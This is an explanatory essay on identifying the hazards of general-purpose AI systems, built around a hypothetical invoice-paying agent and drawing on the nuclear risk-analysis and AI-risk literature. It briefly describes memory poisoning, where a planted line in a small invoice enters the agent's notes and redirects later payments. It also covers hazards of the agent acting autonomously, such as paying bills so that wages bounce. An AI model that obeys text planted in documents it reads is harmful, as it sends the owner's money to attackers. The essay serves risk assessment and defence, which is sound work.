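# Identifying the hazards of AI systems when they cannot all be listed

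## What a hazard is and what it means to know about one

Hazard identification means finding out how a system could cause harm, preferably before it causes any. It is an early step in risk management, the wider practice of finding, estimating and reducing risks, which has a long history in industries such as nuclear power, aerospace and chemical manufacturing. AI developers, independent evaluators and regulators now apply it to general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the methods for managing the risks of such systems into four groups: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. Identification comes first because people have to notice a risk before they can estimate or deliberately reduce it.

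Assessors of a single-purpose machine can often start from a record of how similar machines have failed. General-purpose AI has a much shorter record, and the same model may draft contracts and operate a bank account, with different hazards in each job. Nobody can list all the hazards, and the amount of work involved is not the only reason, so assessors have to decide where to look and keep track of where they have looked.

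### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions with tools, to handle its incoming bills. Suppliers email their invoices to a shared inbox. The agent opens each one, reads the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and compares them with the company's orders. It keeps notes in a file that carries over from day to day, such as which account a supplier uses and whom to ask about a missing order number. It pays bills under 5,000 euros on its own. For anything larger, it prepares the payment and a member of the finance staff releases it.

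One obvious hazard is that the agent may accept a forged invoice, since anyone who has seen a real supplier's invoice can copy the layout, change the account number and email the result.

Another hazard comes from the notes the agent keeps. An invoice for a small sum might include a line falsely stating that a well-known supplier has new bank details. If the agent copies that line into its notes, it may send money to the wrong account weeks later, while handling a genuine invoice. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, mention "memory poisoning" of this general kind among the new kinds of failure that come with autonomy and memory.

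The third hazard can arise without an attacker. Every December one supplier sends a provisional invoice, counts its deliveries, and then sends a corrected invoice under a new number. The clerk who used to do the job threw the provisional invoice away. The agent finds two invoices with different numbers, each within the size of the yearly order, and pays both.

### Hazard, harm, scenario and risk

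A hazard is a source of potential harm, and harm is the injury, loss or damage that results. The wording goes back to documents such as ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. The guide limits harm to people's health, property and the environment. That definition suits a power tool better than an AI agent that handles invoices, because the people harmed by the agent would mostly lose money. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the British product regulator, defines harm more broadly to include economic loss and adverse effects on businesses.

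Specialists also disagree about how broadly to define "hazard". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from systems engineering, treats a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows a standard under which hazards are only one class of "risk source". High voltage is a hazard under this standard, while poor data, a badly specified objective and confusion over who may decide belong to another class because they are not harmful in themselves. This division is awkward to apply to software. Nearly everything dangerous about the invoice agent comes from its instructions, data and permissions, so it is simpler to use "hazard" in the wide sense, meaning any state or behaviour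 that could lead to harm.

A scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. For example, a fraudster copies a supplier's invoice, changes the account number and asks for 4,800 euros. The agent checks that the name and the order match, then pays. The fraudster empties the account before anyone complains. The same hazard can lead to harm through other scenarios, including one in which the fraudster works for the company.

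Risk is a harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces one influential version of this definition to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explain the difference between hazard and risk with the example of a wet floor, which is a hazard. The risk is lower if a fan dries the floor sooner or if people heed the warning sign, and it is lower for young adults than for the elderly, who are hurt more by a fall.

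ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, if the invoice agent receives 5 forged invoices a year and pays 1 in 5, and the bank recovers half of those payments, the expected number of unrecovered payments is 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The payment limit keeps each loss under 5,000 euros unless a person releases a larger sum.

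*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields that coined the terms give them different meanings. In general management, "risk" has a broader meaning. The draft vocabulary in ISO's *Risk management* (2021) defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive.

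The hazard space is the set of all hazards that a system could present in any setting where people might use it, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Even a long hazard register lists only the hazards that somebody has noticed. Similarly, ISO/IEC say that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and that the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards.

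### Finding hazards before estimating them

ISO separates risk identification (finding, recognising and describing risks) from risk analysis, which determines how large they are. ISO/IEC counts hazard identification as part of risk analysis but recommends the same order of work: establishing who will use the product, how they will use it and how they might predictably misuse it, then identifying the hazards, then estimating the risk from each.

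The order of the two steps matters because a colleague can dispute a poor estimate, but a hazard that nobody found has no estimate to dispute. One company whose method appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. An unlikely hazard gets a low score but stays on the list, where a later assessor can raise the score. If somebody says "that would never happen" during the search and the group moves on, the hazard gets no score.

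The two steps are never fully separate. ISO/IEC ask for "reasonably foreseeable" situations and misuse, and deciding what is foreseeable involves some judgement of likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues add that many techniques serve both steps. Still, assessors can make only rough judgements of likelihood while they search for hazards and leave the finer ones for later.

Identifying hazards starts with a description of the system and its setting. For the invoice agent, the system includes the model, the payment tool, the limit of 5,000 euros and the notes file. The setting includes the open inbox, the suppliers and their habits in December. The description needs both, because the same model could not carry a false account number from one week to the next without the notes file, and it might never see a provisional invoice if the suppliers were different. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety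 frameworks of many leading AI companies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically what its users connect it to and where they deploy it. An assessment with that emphasis could easily miss the December invoices.

The other main input is people with relevant knowledge and whatever they have written down. Interviews, usability studies and incident reports all help, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports. Such databases may be skewed towards events that drew public attention rather than those that were most probable or most severe.

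Somebody must also decide which harms count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that some safety arguments for advanced AI consider only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under that definition, the invoice agent would probably have no hazards worth listing, though its owner would disagree. Feakins and colleagues leave open who should decide which harms count, and consider the question pressing wherever a regulator will judge the result.

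Identification usually produces a risk register, a maintained record of what the assessors found. Registers are established practice outside AI. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds the cybersecurity risk guidance of NIST, the US standards institute, around them. An auditor needs more than a list of hazards. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to include the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and each change over time. A short register for the invoice agent might look like this.

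| Hazard | How the assessors found it | Assumption | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts forged invoices | Fraud reports from other companies | Anyone can email the inbox | 1 |
| Text from an invoice enters the notes and redirects later payments | Review of the agent's memory | Nobody checks the notes | 1 |
| The agent pays both a provisional invoice and its correction | Interview with the former clerk | Corrections carry new numbers | 2 |

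The column of assumptions helps show which entries to revisit when something changes. If the company starts having a person check the notes every evening, the second entry needs another look, but the first probably does not. The table has no column for likelihood because likelihood belongs to the analysis that follows.

### Four states of knowledge

Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks into four cells by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them, since either can be true without the other. This is commonly called the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who made its phrases famous. The table gives the methods they suggest for each cell.

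| | Assessors are aware of it | Assessors are not aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand it** | Known knowns: measurement, quantification, systematic reduction of the hazard space | Unknown knowns: monitoring in use, rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions |
| **They do not understand it** | Known unknowns: scenario modelling, simulation, forward-looking threat modelling | Unknown unknowns: adaptive threat modelling, exploration of failure modes, repeated assessment |

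The forged invoice is a known known. The company's assessors are aware of it, understand how the fraud works, and can measure the agent's weakness by sending it a few hundred forgeries and counting how many it pays.

The poisoned notes are a known unknown. The assessors know that text from an invoice can end up in the notes, but they do not know what wording gets it there, how long it keeps affecting payments, or whether a later correct entry cancels it.

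Before the interview with the clerk, the December invoices were an unknown known. The clerk knew about them in some detail but had never thought of them as a hazard, and the assessors had never heard of them. Unknown knowns are easy to overlook, but one conversation may be enough to uncover them.

Nobody can give an example for the fourth cell in advance, because anyone who writes down "the agent might do this" is already aware of the hazard, and it no longer belongs in that cell. Examples can only be given in hindsight. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the stock market crash of 1987, which they count as a known unknown for a few foresighted people and an unknown unknown for almost everybody else.

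The example also shows that a hazard's cell depends on whose knowledge is being described, and when. Suppose that a bank's fraud team has dealt with thieves who first get a supplier's telephone number changed in a customer's records, so that a later call to confirm new bank details reaches the thieves. For the fraud team, this hazard is a known known. The developer of the model behind the invoice agent may never have heard of it, and may not have considered that the notes could hold telephone numbers. But the developer may know a great deal that the bank does not about how models react to instructions hidden in documents. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that "we have no evidence of other hazards" unless they know who took part in the search.

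### Two ways of searching

Assessors have two broad ways of moving hazards out of the right-hand column. In a structured search, they work through categories fixed in advance. They might take the agent's characteristics one at a time (its memory, its access to the bank, its freedom to act without approval) and ask what could go wrong with each. In an open-ended search, they do not decide beforehand what would count as a finding. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar distinction between starting from documented risks, such as published taxonomies, and eliciting new ones from stakeholders and experts.

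Structured search mostly extends what people already know. The category "memory" leads fairly directly to the poisoned notes, and a question about unusual invoices might have brought out the clerk's story. Structured search is less good at finding hazards that fit no category on the list, so open-ended search is used for those. Searchers cannot say in advance what an open-ended search will find, or whether it will find anything, which is one reason why dividing effort between the two kinds of search takes some thought.

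Either way, finding a hazard makes people aware of it but does not make them understand it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a novel hazard that emerges as a system grows starts as an unknown unknown and can become a known unknown when it is detected. Suppose a tester uses the invoice agent for a month, with no instruction except to report anything odd, and notices that some bills go out late whenever the notes file is long. The company can now add the delay to its register but cannot explain it. To make it a known known, somebody has to find out why the delay happens and which payments it affects.

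## Why no list of AI harms can be complete

Adding the late payments brings the invoice agent's register to four entries, and nobody at the company knows how many are missing. Engineers who analysed nuclear power stations in the 1970s faced the same problem, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI.

### Triplets and a residual category

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, write their triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequences as (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ). The risk is the whole set of such triplets, one for each scenario:

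R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

One invented triplet for the invoice agent might be (the agent pays a forged invoice and the bank cannot recover the money; about a 40% chance in a year; a loss of 4,800 euros).

Kaplan and Garrick then paraphrase a critic who would never trust such a set. The true list is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the critic worries about the scenarios analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. The company's alternative to the agent is a clerk, and nobody can list everything a clerk might do wrong either. The gaps may differ in size, though, because the company has employed clerks for decades and has used the agent for only a few months.

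Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to add an entry, number N + 1, for all scenarios not on the list, which makes the set logically complete. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, still teaches this method. Kaplan and Garrick admit that it looks like a trick, but it replaces an emotional question with one about how probable the unlisted scenarios are. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about this, which is that none of these scenarios has happened yet, since they would have listed any that had. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much this should change their estimate.

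Suppose the company's assessors initially think it equally likely that unlisted scenarios cause a loss once a year on average or once every ten years. If losses occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of two years without one is e⁻² = 0.135 in the first case and e⁻⁰·² = 0.819 in the second. After two years without a loss, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.819), or about 14%. After three months without a loss, it would still be about 44%.

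A weakness of the method is that whenever an unlisted scenario occurs, the analysts move it to the list, which leaves the residual category with no recorded incidents. A company that has had four unlisted incidents and then listed each one can show the same clean record as a company that has had none. Assessors who use the method should therefore also count how often they have added a scenario only after it occurred.

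### What the Lewis review asked for instead

Kaplan and Garrick's critic was attacking the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a pioneering attempt to calculate how often American reactors would have serious accidents and how bad these would be. The study took three years and cost 3 million dollars, according to a history from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. After a long controversy, the NRC commissioned a review from a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which produced the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

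The study team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one event, such as a broken pipe, and follows its possible consequences. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back through its possible causes. Lewis and colleagues write that a real system may contain billions of such paths, so every method of analysis has to select a part small enough to handle.

The panel called it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing these trees. Analysts can instead aim for reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. The panel took "significant" to mean a factor of two or more in the overall risk, which made completeness easier to discuss. The questions were then whether the study team knew enough engineering to write down every significant sequence and whether it stopped calculating too soon.

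The panel disagreed about how much unidentified sequences could add to the estimated risk. Some members concluded that they might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, well short of ten. They cited several hundred reactor-years of experience and the fact that nobody had since found a sequence that doubled or tripled the estimate. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify so much confidence about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. Where data are poor, the panel recommended that analysts state the limits of their knowledge and give bounds where they can, without pressure to put a number on everything.

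The invoice company could try to set this kind of bound by having the bank block the agent from paying out more than 20,000 euros a week. The company could then lose no more than that in a week through the agent's payments, even in a scenario nobody had thought of. The bound does not cover other harms, such as a leaked price list.

### Open-ended uses and users

There are four arguments that lists of harms are harder to complete for AI than for older machines. The most familiar is that nobody knows in advance who will use a general-purpose system, or for what. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes Shevlane and colleagues (2023), who wrote that developers cannot fully anticipate before release how a model will behave in a complex setting, partly because users may find new applications or new ways of prompting it.

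The problem of unforeseen uses hardly applies to a power station, which has one purpose and trained operators. It applies somewhat to cars, because drivers do things the makers never intended, but a car's size, shape and engine limit what anyone can do with it. A model that can write, program and operate other software has much looser limits.

The argument is weaker for products built on such a model. The company can confine its agent to invoices, which leaves only a few unforeseen uses, such as a manager asking it which suppliers to drop. New uses also often cause familiar types of harm. For example, a payment tool might be used in a thousand unexpected ways that all send money to the wrong account. Open-ended use is therefore good evidence that nobody can list all the scenarios, but weaker evidence that nobody can list the broad types of harm.

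### Adversaries

Attackers, unlike accidents, seek out the gaps in a list. Suppose the assessors skip one type of forgery because it is rare. A fraudster whose first attempts fail will try other types, and one that nobody tested has a good chance of working. It may then become common because the assessors left it out. This is a problem for the assurance that Lewis and colleagues hoped for, since an omitted contribution that starts small may grow once somebody finds it.

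Power stations also have adversaries, but the Reactor Safety Study left out the risk from sabotage. Lewis and colleagues thought this was appropriate because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The study team could still draw on other analyses, which concluded that thick walls and emergency cooling also hinder saboteurs, and that the worst sabotage should do no more damage than the worst accident.

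Plants and cars have attackers too, but a saboteur usually needs access to the plant and a thief needs to get at the car. Anyone can email an AI agent that handles invoices as often as they like, and a trick that works on one company's agent may also work on others built on the same model. The argument from attackers is therefore considerably stronger for AI. It is mostly about how much harm an omission does, though, because attackers make a list less complete only when they invent something new.

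### Changes after the assessment

An adequate list of AI harms may be out of date within months. Lists of reactor hazards have the same problem. Lewis and colleagues describe the Kahl reactor in Germany, where the protective plastic coating on all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit had not cured properly, so the relays could fail to open when the current went off. Engineers corrected a similar problem at the Monticello plant in the United States during tests before it began operating. An analyst working only from the design of the circuit could easily have missed the bad coating.

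The invoice agent changes more than a car does. Cars wear out and get new parts, and many now get new software, but driving remains much the same task. The agent's notes change every evening, and a new version of the model may change how it reads every invoice. The Bayesian calculation above assumed a steady rate of losses, so two years without a loss under the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

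Reassessment partly solves the problem. The company could keep the same model, check the notes and repeat its search after every change, and its list would then go out of date more slowly. It would still go out of date, because the company cannot stop its suppliers and the fraudsters from changing.

### Events that nobody has conceived

Carpenter and colleagues think that the most advanced AI systems present radical uncertainty, in which analysts cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. This differs from Knightian uncertainty, in which analysts can name the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues also think that people make radical uncertainty worse by inferring future risks only from past experience.

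Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. The main unknown is how often it will happen at a given dose. Climate scientists also know what to measure, such as temperature and sea level. Carpenter and colleagues add that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable. Part of the difficulty with AI may therefore be that it is new.

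The problem shows up in a simple insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

where n is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one event. To use the model, an insurer needs a probability distribution for Z, and that requires some idea of what the events could be. On the standard textbook account, which Carpenter and colleagues follow, analysts can assign probabilities only to events that they can describe and tell apart.

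Kaplan and Garrick, however, assign a probability to scenarios that nobody has thought of. The two papers differ partly over what probability is. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a measure of a state of knowledge, and they cite the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, among others, for the foundations of that view. Carpenter and colleagues name de Finetti in a footnote as someone who did not accept the textbook account.

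The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the residual category can have a probability. "Something that is not on our list will cost us money this year" describes an event well enough for people to bet on it. The third member of the triplet, the consequence, is harder to estimate. An unlisted scenario might cost the company 50 euros or put it out of business, and knowing that none has happened yet is little help in deciding which.

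In principle the same is true of a reactor, but reactor analysts know which outcome they are trying to prevent. Lewis and colleagues explain that the probability calculations in the Reactor Safety Study kept only the sequences that end in a melted core. Analysts may overlook a path to a meltdown, but they can work backwards from the meltdown to look for it. Car designers can do much the same with collisions and fires. A general-purpose AI system has no short list of bad outcomes to work backwards from. The invoice agent is somewhere in between, because most of the harm it could do involves a payment.

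Evidence for harms that nobody has thought of has to be indirect. But the argument that no list can be complete does not imply that these harms will always stay unknown. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have not imagined, those they have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. They propose writing detailed scenarios to shrink the first group.

### How far existing lists differ

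If complete lists existed, independent authors should arrive at similar ones. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. This total counts some risks more than once, because many frameworks include the same risk in different words.

*The AI Risk Repository*, a preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), contains 1,612 risks from 65 documents in its 2025 update, the newest version with a figure for how much each framework covers. The team searched a large academic database and several preprint servers and, with expert suggestions included, found 17,288 articles. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945, when they were no longer finding anything useful in the ranking. More than half of the articles were therefore never screened. The reviewers kept 43 documents and added 22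 by March 2025, mostly from later suggestions.

The reviewers recorded each risk as it appeared in the source. To sort the risks by subject, they tried to fit them all into an existing taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas, and changed the categories when some did not fit. The risks that most often did not fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition or weak governance among their developers. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

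On average, a document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, or 33%. The narrowest mentions one and the broadest 19. The average was much the same in the first version of the repository, at 34% of 23 subdomains, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. Some subdomains appear in most documents and others in hardly any:

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
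| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

The poisoned notes fall under security vulnerabilities. If the company had picked one of these documents at random as its checklist, there would have been only about a one in three chance that the document mentioned security vulnerabilities.

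A low figure does not always mean a poor framework, since some frameworks cover only language models or one class of harm. But the 33% is generous, because even a brief mention counts as coverage. The subdomains also come from these same frameworks, so a hazard that all of them missed does not lower any framework's score.

Combining lists helps only where they omit different harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, has also examined a collection of AI governance documents, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks are among the least covered subjects in those documents too.

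### A list with an entry for "everything else"

One objection is that a complete list is easy to write if its last entry is "everything else". Kaplan and Garrick's residual category is such an entry. Slattery and colleagues have a second taxonomy that sorts risks by who causes them, whether anyone intends them, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each question has "other" as a possible answer, partly for risks whose descriptions were unclear or gave more than one answer. "Other" accounts for 20% of the risks when they are sorted by cause, 31% by intent and 25% by timing.

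The objection is correct that a list of categories can be complete. Two categories, "attacks" and "everything that is not an attack", cover every hazard of the invoice agent. The second category included the December invoices from the start, but the company could do nothing about them until an interview with the clerk identified them as a specific hazard. It could then have the agent look for a provisional invoice before paying a corrected one.

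Nobody can write a test for an "everything else" entry in a list of harms, or ask a colleague to fix it. The entry can still be a reason to keep some money in reserve or to cap an AI agent's weekly payments. But even those precautions depend on a guess about what the unlisted harms are, because the cap helps only if the harm happens through a payment.

Categories and the hazards in them differ only in how specific they are. Kaplan and Garrick point out that even a scenario such as "pipe break" is a category, covering breaks of many kinds and sizes. For practical purposes, an entry is specific enough if somebody could check whether the system has the problem. "Pays both a provisional invoice and its correction" passes that test, but "lack of capability or robustness" does not. The more specific the entries are, the less plausible it is that a list includes every one, especially because the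 number of possible entries grows quickly when assessors combine characteristics.

What an assessor claims to have completed therefore matters. An assessor can truthfully say "We looked for hazards in all 24 subdomains", and a colleague can check this against the assessor's records. But the assessor may still have missed the December invoices, which come under "lack of capability or robustness" along with any number of hazards that nobody has found.

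## Generating hazards from a system's characteristics

A checklist of 24 subdomains covers only harms that somebody has already described. Assessors can also use factoring, which means describing the system as a set of characteristics and asking what could go wrong with each one. The list of characteristics is finite, so assessors know when they have finished.

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment built a method on this idea. They call a characteristic an "aspect" and the method "aspect-oriented hazard analysis". They aim to sample hazards from many parts of the hazard space. The method is part of a larger framework for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which assessors then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is.

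### Four categories and five levels

The method relies on a taxonomy with five levels. At the top are four categories. Capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances describe the system and its connections to the world, which is where a hazard starts. Impact domains describe where the harm ends up. The categories divide into groups, and the groups into characteristics:

| Category | What it covers | Groups | Characteristics | Examples |
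|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | 5 | 32 | Autonomy, deductive reasoning, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 1 | 5 | Software and AI engineering, social sciences |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | 1 | 6 | Access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | 3 | 18 | A person's economic situation, social cohesion, ecosystems |
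| Total | | 10 | 61 | |

The numbers are counts of the entries in the paper's appendix. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the PRA for AI project's website, lists the same 61 characteristics.

The two levels below the characteristics are clusters of hazards and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage only at the three upper levels. The entries on the two lower levels are illustrations, and assessors have to add the hazards that apply to their own system. Counting the examples in the accompanying workbook would reveal little, because the invoice company and a hospital have to consider different hazards.

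Assessors can adapt these entries from catalogues in older fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK, which describes the techniques of computer attackers. From its entry for phishing, an assessor might infer that an AI system could write a deceptive message for one particular victim. Assessors can also use reports on a single sector, such as finance, or repositories of AI risks like the one that Slattery and colleagues maintain. They can ask experts and the people whom the system affects, or use a language model to generate ideas that a person then sifts. This method therefore still uses existing lists, as sources of examples to put under headings that come from elsewhere.

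More than half of the 61 characteristics are capabilities, while nearly everything that makes the invoice agent dangerous in practice (the payment tool, the open inbox, the spending limit) has to fit under six affordances. The biosphere also has six characteristics, so an assessor who gave every characteristic equal time would spend as long on ecosystems as on the agent's access to the bank. The method doesn't require equal time, but the company would need to plan how to divide it.

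### Raising one characteristic at a time

For each characteristic, assessors carry out what Wisakanto and colleagues call a bottleneck analysis. They hold the other characteristics fixed, imagine this one increasing to its highest plausible level, and look for points along the way where a new kind of harm becomes possible.

Holding the rest fixed helps assessors learn which property to watch. If they raised everything at once, they would soon be imagining a system that could do anything. But real changes often come together, so assessors have to look at combinations separately. For example, a manager who lets the agent pay larger bills may give it a second bank account in the same week.

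Deciding what is "plausible" takes a good deal of judgement. The answer depends on the resources, settings and uses that the system might have within the scope of the assessment, which assessors record before they start. The scope may cover a single version of a model or a whole product line, including future versions, and it may run for one year or five. In the company's case, the assessment might cover the present model for one year. Managers might well loosen the agent's rules in that time, but they are much less likely to put it in charge of the company.

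The workbook offers scales to help with this, each running from 1 to 9. On the scale for how richly a system can model the world, a system at level 3 can predict the direct results of its own outputs, and one at level 6 can model what other intelligent agents might do. At level 8, it extends its model to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence". Assessors of an invoice agent can probably ignore that level, and it is hard to see how anyone would test for it. For a narrow product, a scale in the company's own terms is likely to work better. An invented one for the agent's autonomy might look like this:

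| What the agent may do without approval | Harm that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Prepare payments, all of which a person releases | A wrong payment that the person also fails to notice |
| Pay bills under 5,000 euros (the present rule) | A run of small wrong payments before anyone looks |
| Pay bills of any size | A single very large loss, or a shortage of cash |
| Pay bills of any size and hold back payment when it disputes a bill | A supplier that stops delivering |

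Every row has the same model, payment tool, inbox and notes. Each step up removes a point where a person would have looked at something. The assessors can now ask what else that person did besides catching the agent's mistakes.

### Harm from success and harm from failure

At each level, assessors look for two types of hazard. Incompetence-based hazards arise when a system fails to do what people want, and competence-based hazards arise when it succeeds at something that turns out to be harmful. Wisakanto and colleagues think that the familiar measures of AI systems, such as accuracy and robustness, deal mostly with failure, but they expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms. Competence-based hazards are also harder to test for, because the system may meet every written requirement.

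Suppose the managers let the agent pay bills of any size, and a Swedish supplier sends a bill for 40,000 kronor, which is worth less than 4,000 euros. The number matches the order, so the agent pays 40,000 euros. Under the present rule, a member of the finance staff would have had to release a payment of that size and might have noticed the currency.

Harm that arises when the agent does its task correctly takes more thought to identify. On the 25th of the month, the company has 60,000 euros in its account and must pay 45,000 euros in wages on the 28th. Two genuine bills for 15,000 euros each arrive, both due in 30 days. The agent checks them, finds nothing wrong and pays them the same day. That leaves 30,000 euros, and the bank rejects the wage payments. Under the present rule, the agent would have prepared the two payments for a colleague to release, and the colleague, who knows when payday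 is, would have waited until some customers had paid.

A list of familiar risks would probably have missed this hazard, because it involves no attacker, leak of private data or discrimination. The nearest subdomain in the repository of Slattery and colleagues is perhaps "lack of capability or robustness". But an assessor who started from that heading would probably test whether the agent reads invoices correctly, and the agent would pass. To find the unpaid wages, the assessor would need to ask what happens if the agent pays every bill correctly and nobody has to approve the payments.

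An accountant might have thought of payday without any method. The example is also invented, so it can show how the questions lead to a hazard but not how often they do in practice.

Some hazards combine success and failure. At the highest level of autonomy, the agent might correctly notice that a supplier delivered 98 boxes instead of 100 and withhold the whole payment. If it does not understand that nobody else makes the part in those boxes, it may stop the company's production. Wisakanto and colleagues consider such combinations important because AI systems can be very good at one task and surprisingly poor at a related one.

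The line between the two types is not sharp. One could say the agent failed in the payday case too, since a good clerk would have thought about wages. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that all failures could be traced back to an inadequate design or specification. This ambiguity hardly matters for finding hazards, because assessors who ask both questions will find the unpaid wages under one heading or the other.

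Safety engineers have long worried that a system can cause harm while doing what it was built to do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf makes this argument by separating system requirements from safety requirements. In her example of an automated car, a system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane before a turn, and a safety requirement is that it does not cross into a lane if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. For the invoice agent, "pay bills before they are due" is a system requirement. After the payday analysis, the company could add a safety requirement that no payment may take the balance below the next wage bill.

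### Tracing forwards and backwards

A hazard such as "the agent ignores payday" is only the beginning of a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace the whole path from a characteristic of the system to the harm. A full path has six elements, and for the wages they might be:

1. The source is the agent's autonomy.
2. The hazard next to the source is that the agent pays valid bills without regard to wages.
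3. The intermediate steps are that two large bills arrive on the 25th and the balance falls to 30,000 euros.
4. The mechanism that carries the risk forward is a coincidence, because the bills do harm only if they arrive shortly before payday and before the customers pay.
5. The last hazard before the harm is that the bank rejects the wage payments.
6. The impact domain is the economic situation of the employees, some of whom cannot pay their rent.

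This is forward tracing, and event trees can help with it. The assessors can check each step and ask what would break the chain. For instance, the weekly cap of 20,000 euros that the company considered earlier would have blocked the second bill. The account would still hold 45,000 euros, just enough for the wages, although nobody proposed the cap with payday in mind.

In backward tracing, assessors start from a harm and ask what would have to happen first, as in a fault tree. Here, the harm is that staff are not paid on the 28th. The account might hold too little money because the agent paid bills early or customers paid late. Or it might hold enough money, but the bank will not release it, perhaps because the agent made 40 payments within a minute at three in the morning and the bank froze the account for suspected fraud.

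The frozen account is a new hazard. The assessors missed it when they traced forwards from autonomy because it starts from the agent's speed. They might have found it later under "speed and scale", but starting from the harm let them find it without thinking of speed first.

For the fourth element, the framework lists 26 mechanisms by which a risk can spread or grow, such as "accumulation", "targeted misuse" and "economic effect". Assessors can also use the list to generate hazards, by applying another mechanism to a path they already have. "Correlation", for example, is harm that appears only when many users or copies of a system make related decisions. The invoice company might lose little if its agent holds back one supplier's bill because of an unfamiliar layout. But if 200 customers of that supplier use agents built on the same model, all of them may hold back their payments in the same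 month, and the supplier may go bankrupt. An assessor who considered only the company and its own agent could easily overlook this.

These additional analyses are optional and take time. Wisakanto and colleagues say a thorough assessment needs considerable resources and several kinds of expertise, which a small organisation may not have.

### Recording why the search stopped

Assessors eventually have to move on from autonomy to the next characteristic. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the right amount of sampling depends on the characteristic, the context and the information available, and they give no fixed number of hazards or hours. Before moving on, assessors must write down why they thought they had done enough.

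For the invoice agent, an invented entry might read: "For autonomy, we considered the agent paying bills of any size and holding back disputed ones, within the next year, with the same model and tools. We assumed it cannot see the wage calendar. We stopped after two further meetings produced only variants of hazards already in the register. We did not consider periods when all the finance staff are on holiday."

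The last sentence may be the most useful, because a later assessor can begin with the holidays and will know to return to the payday hazard if somebody connects the agent to the wage calendar. If the entry read only "autonomy: complete", the next assessor would have to repeat the work or take it on trust.

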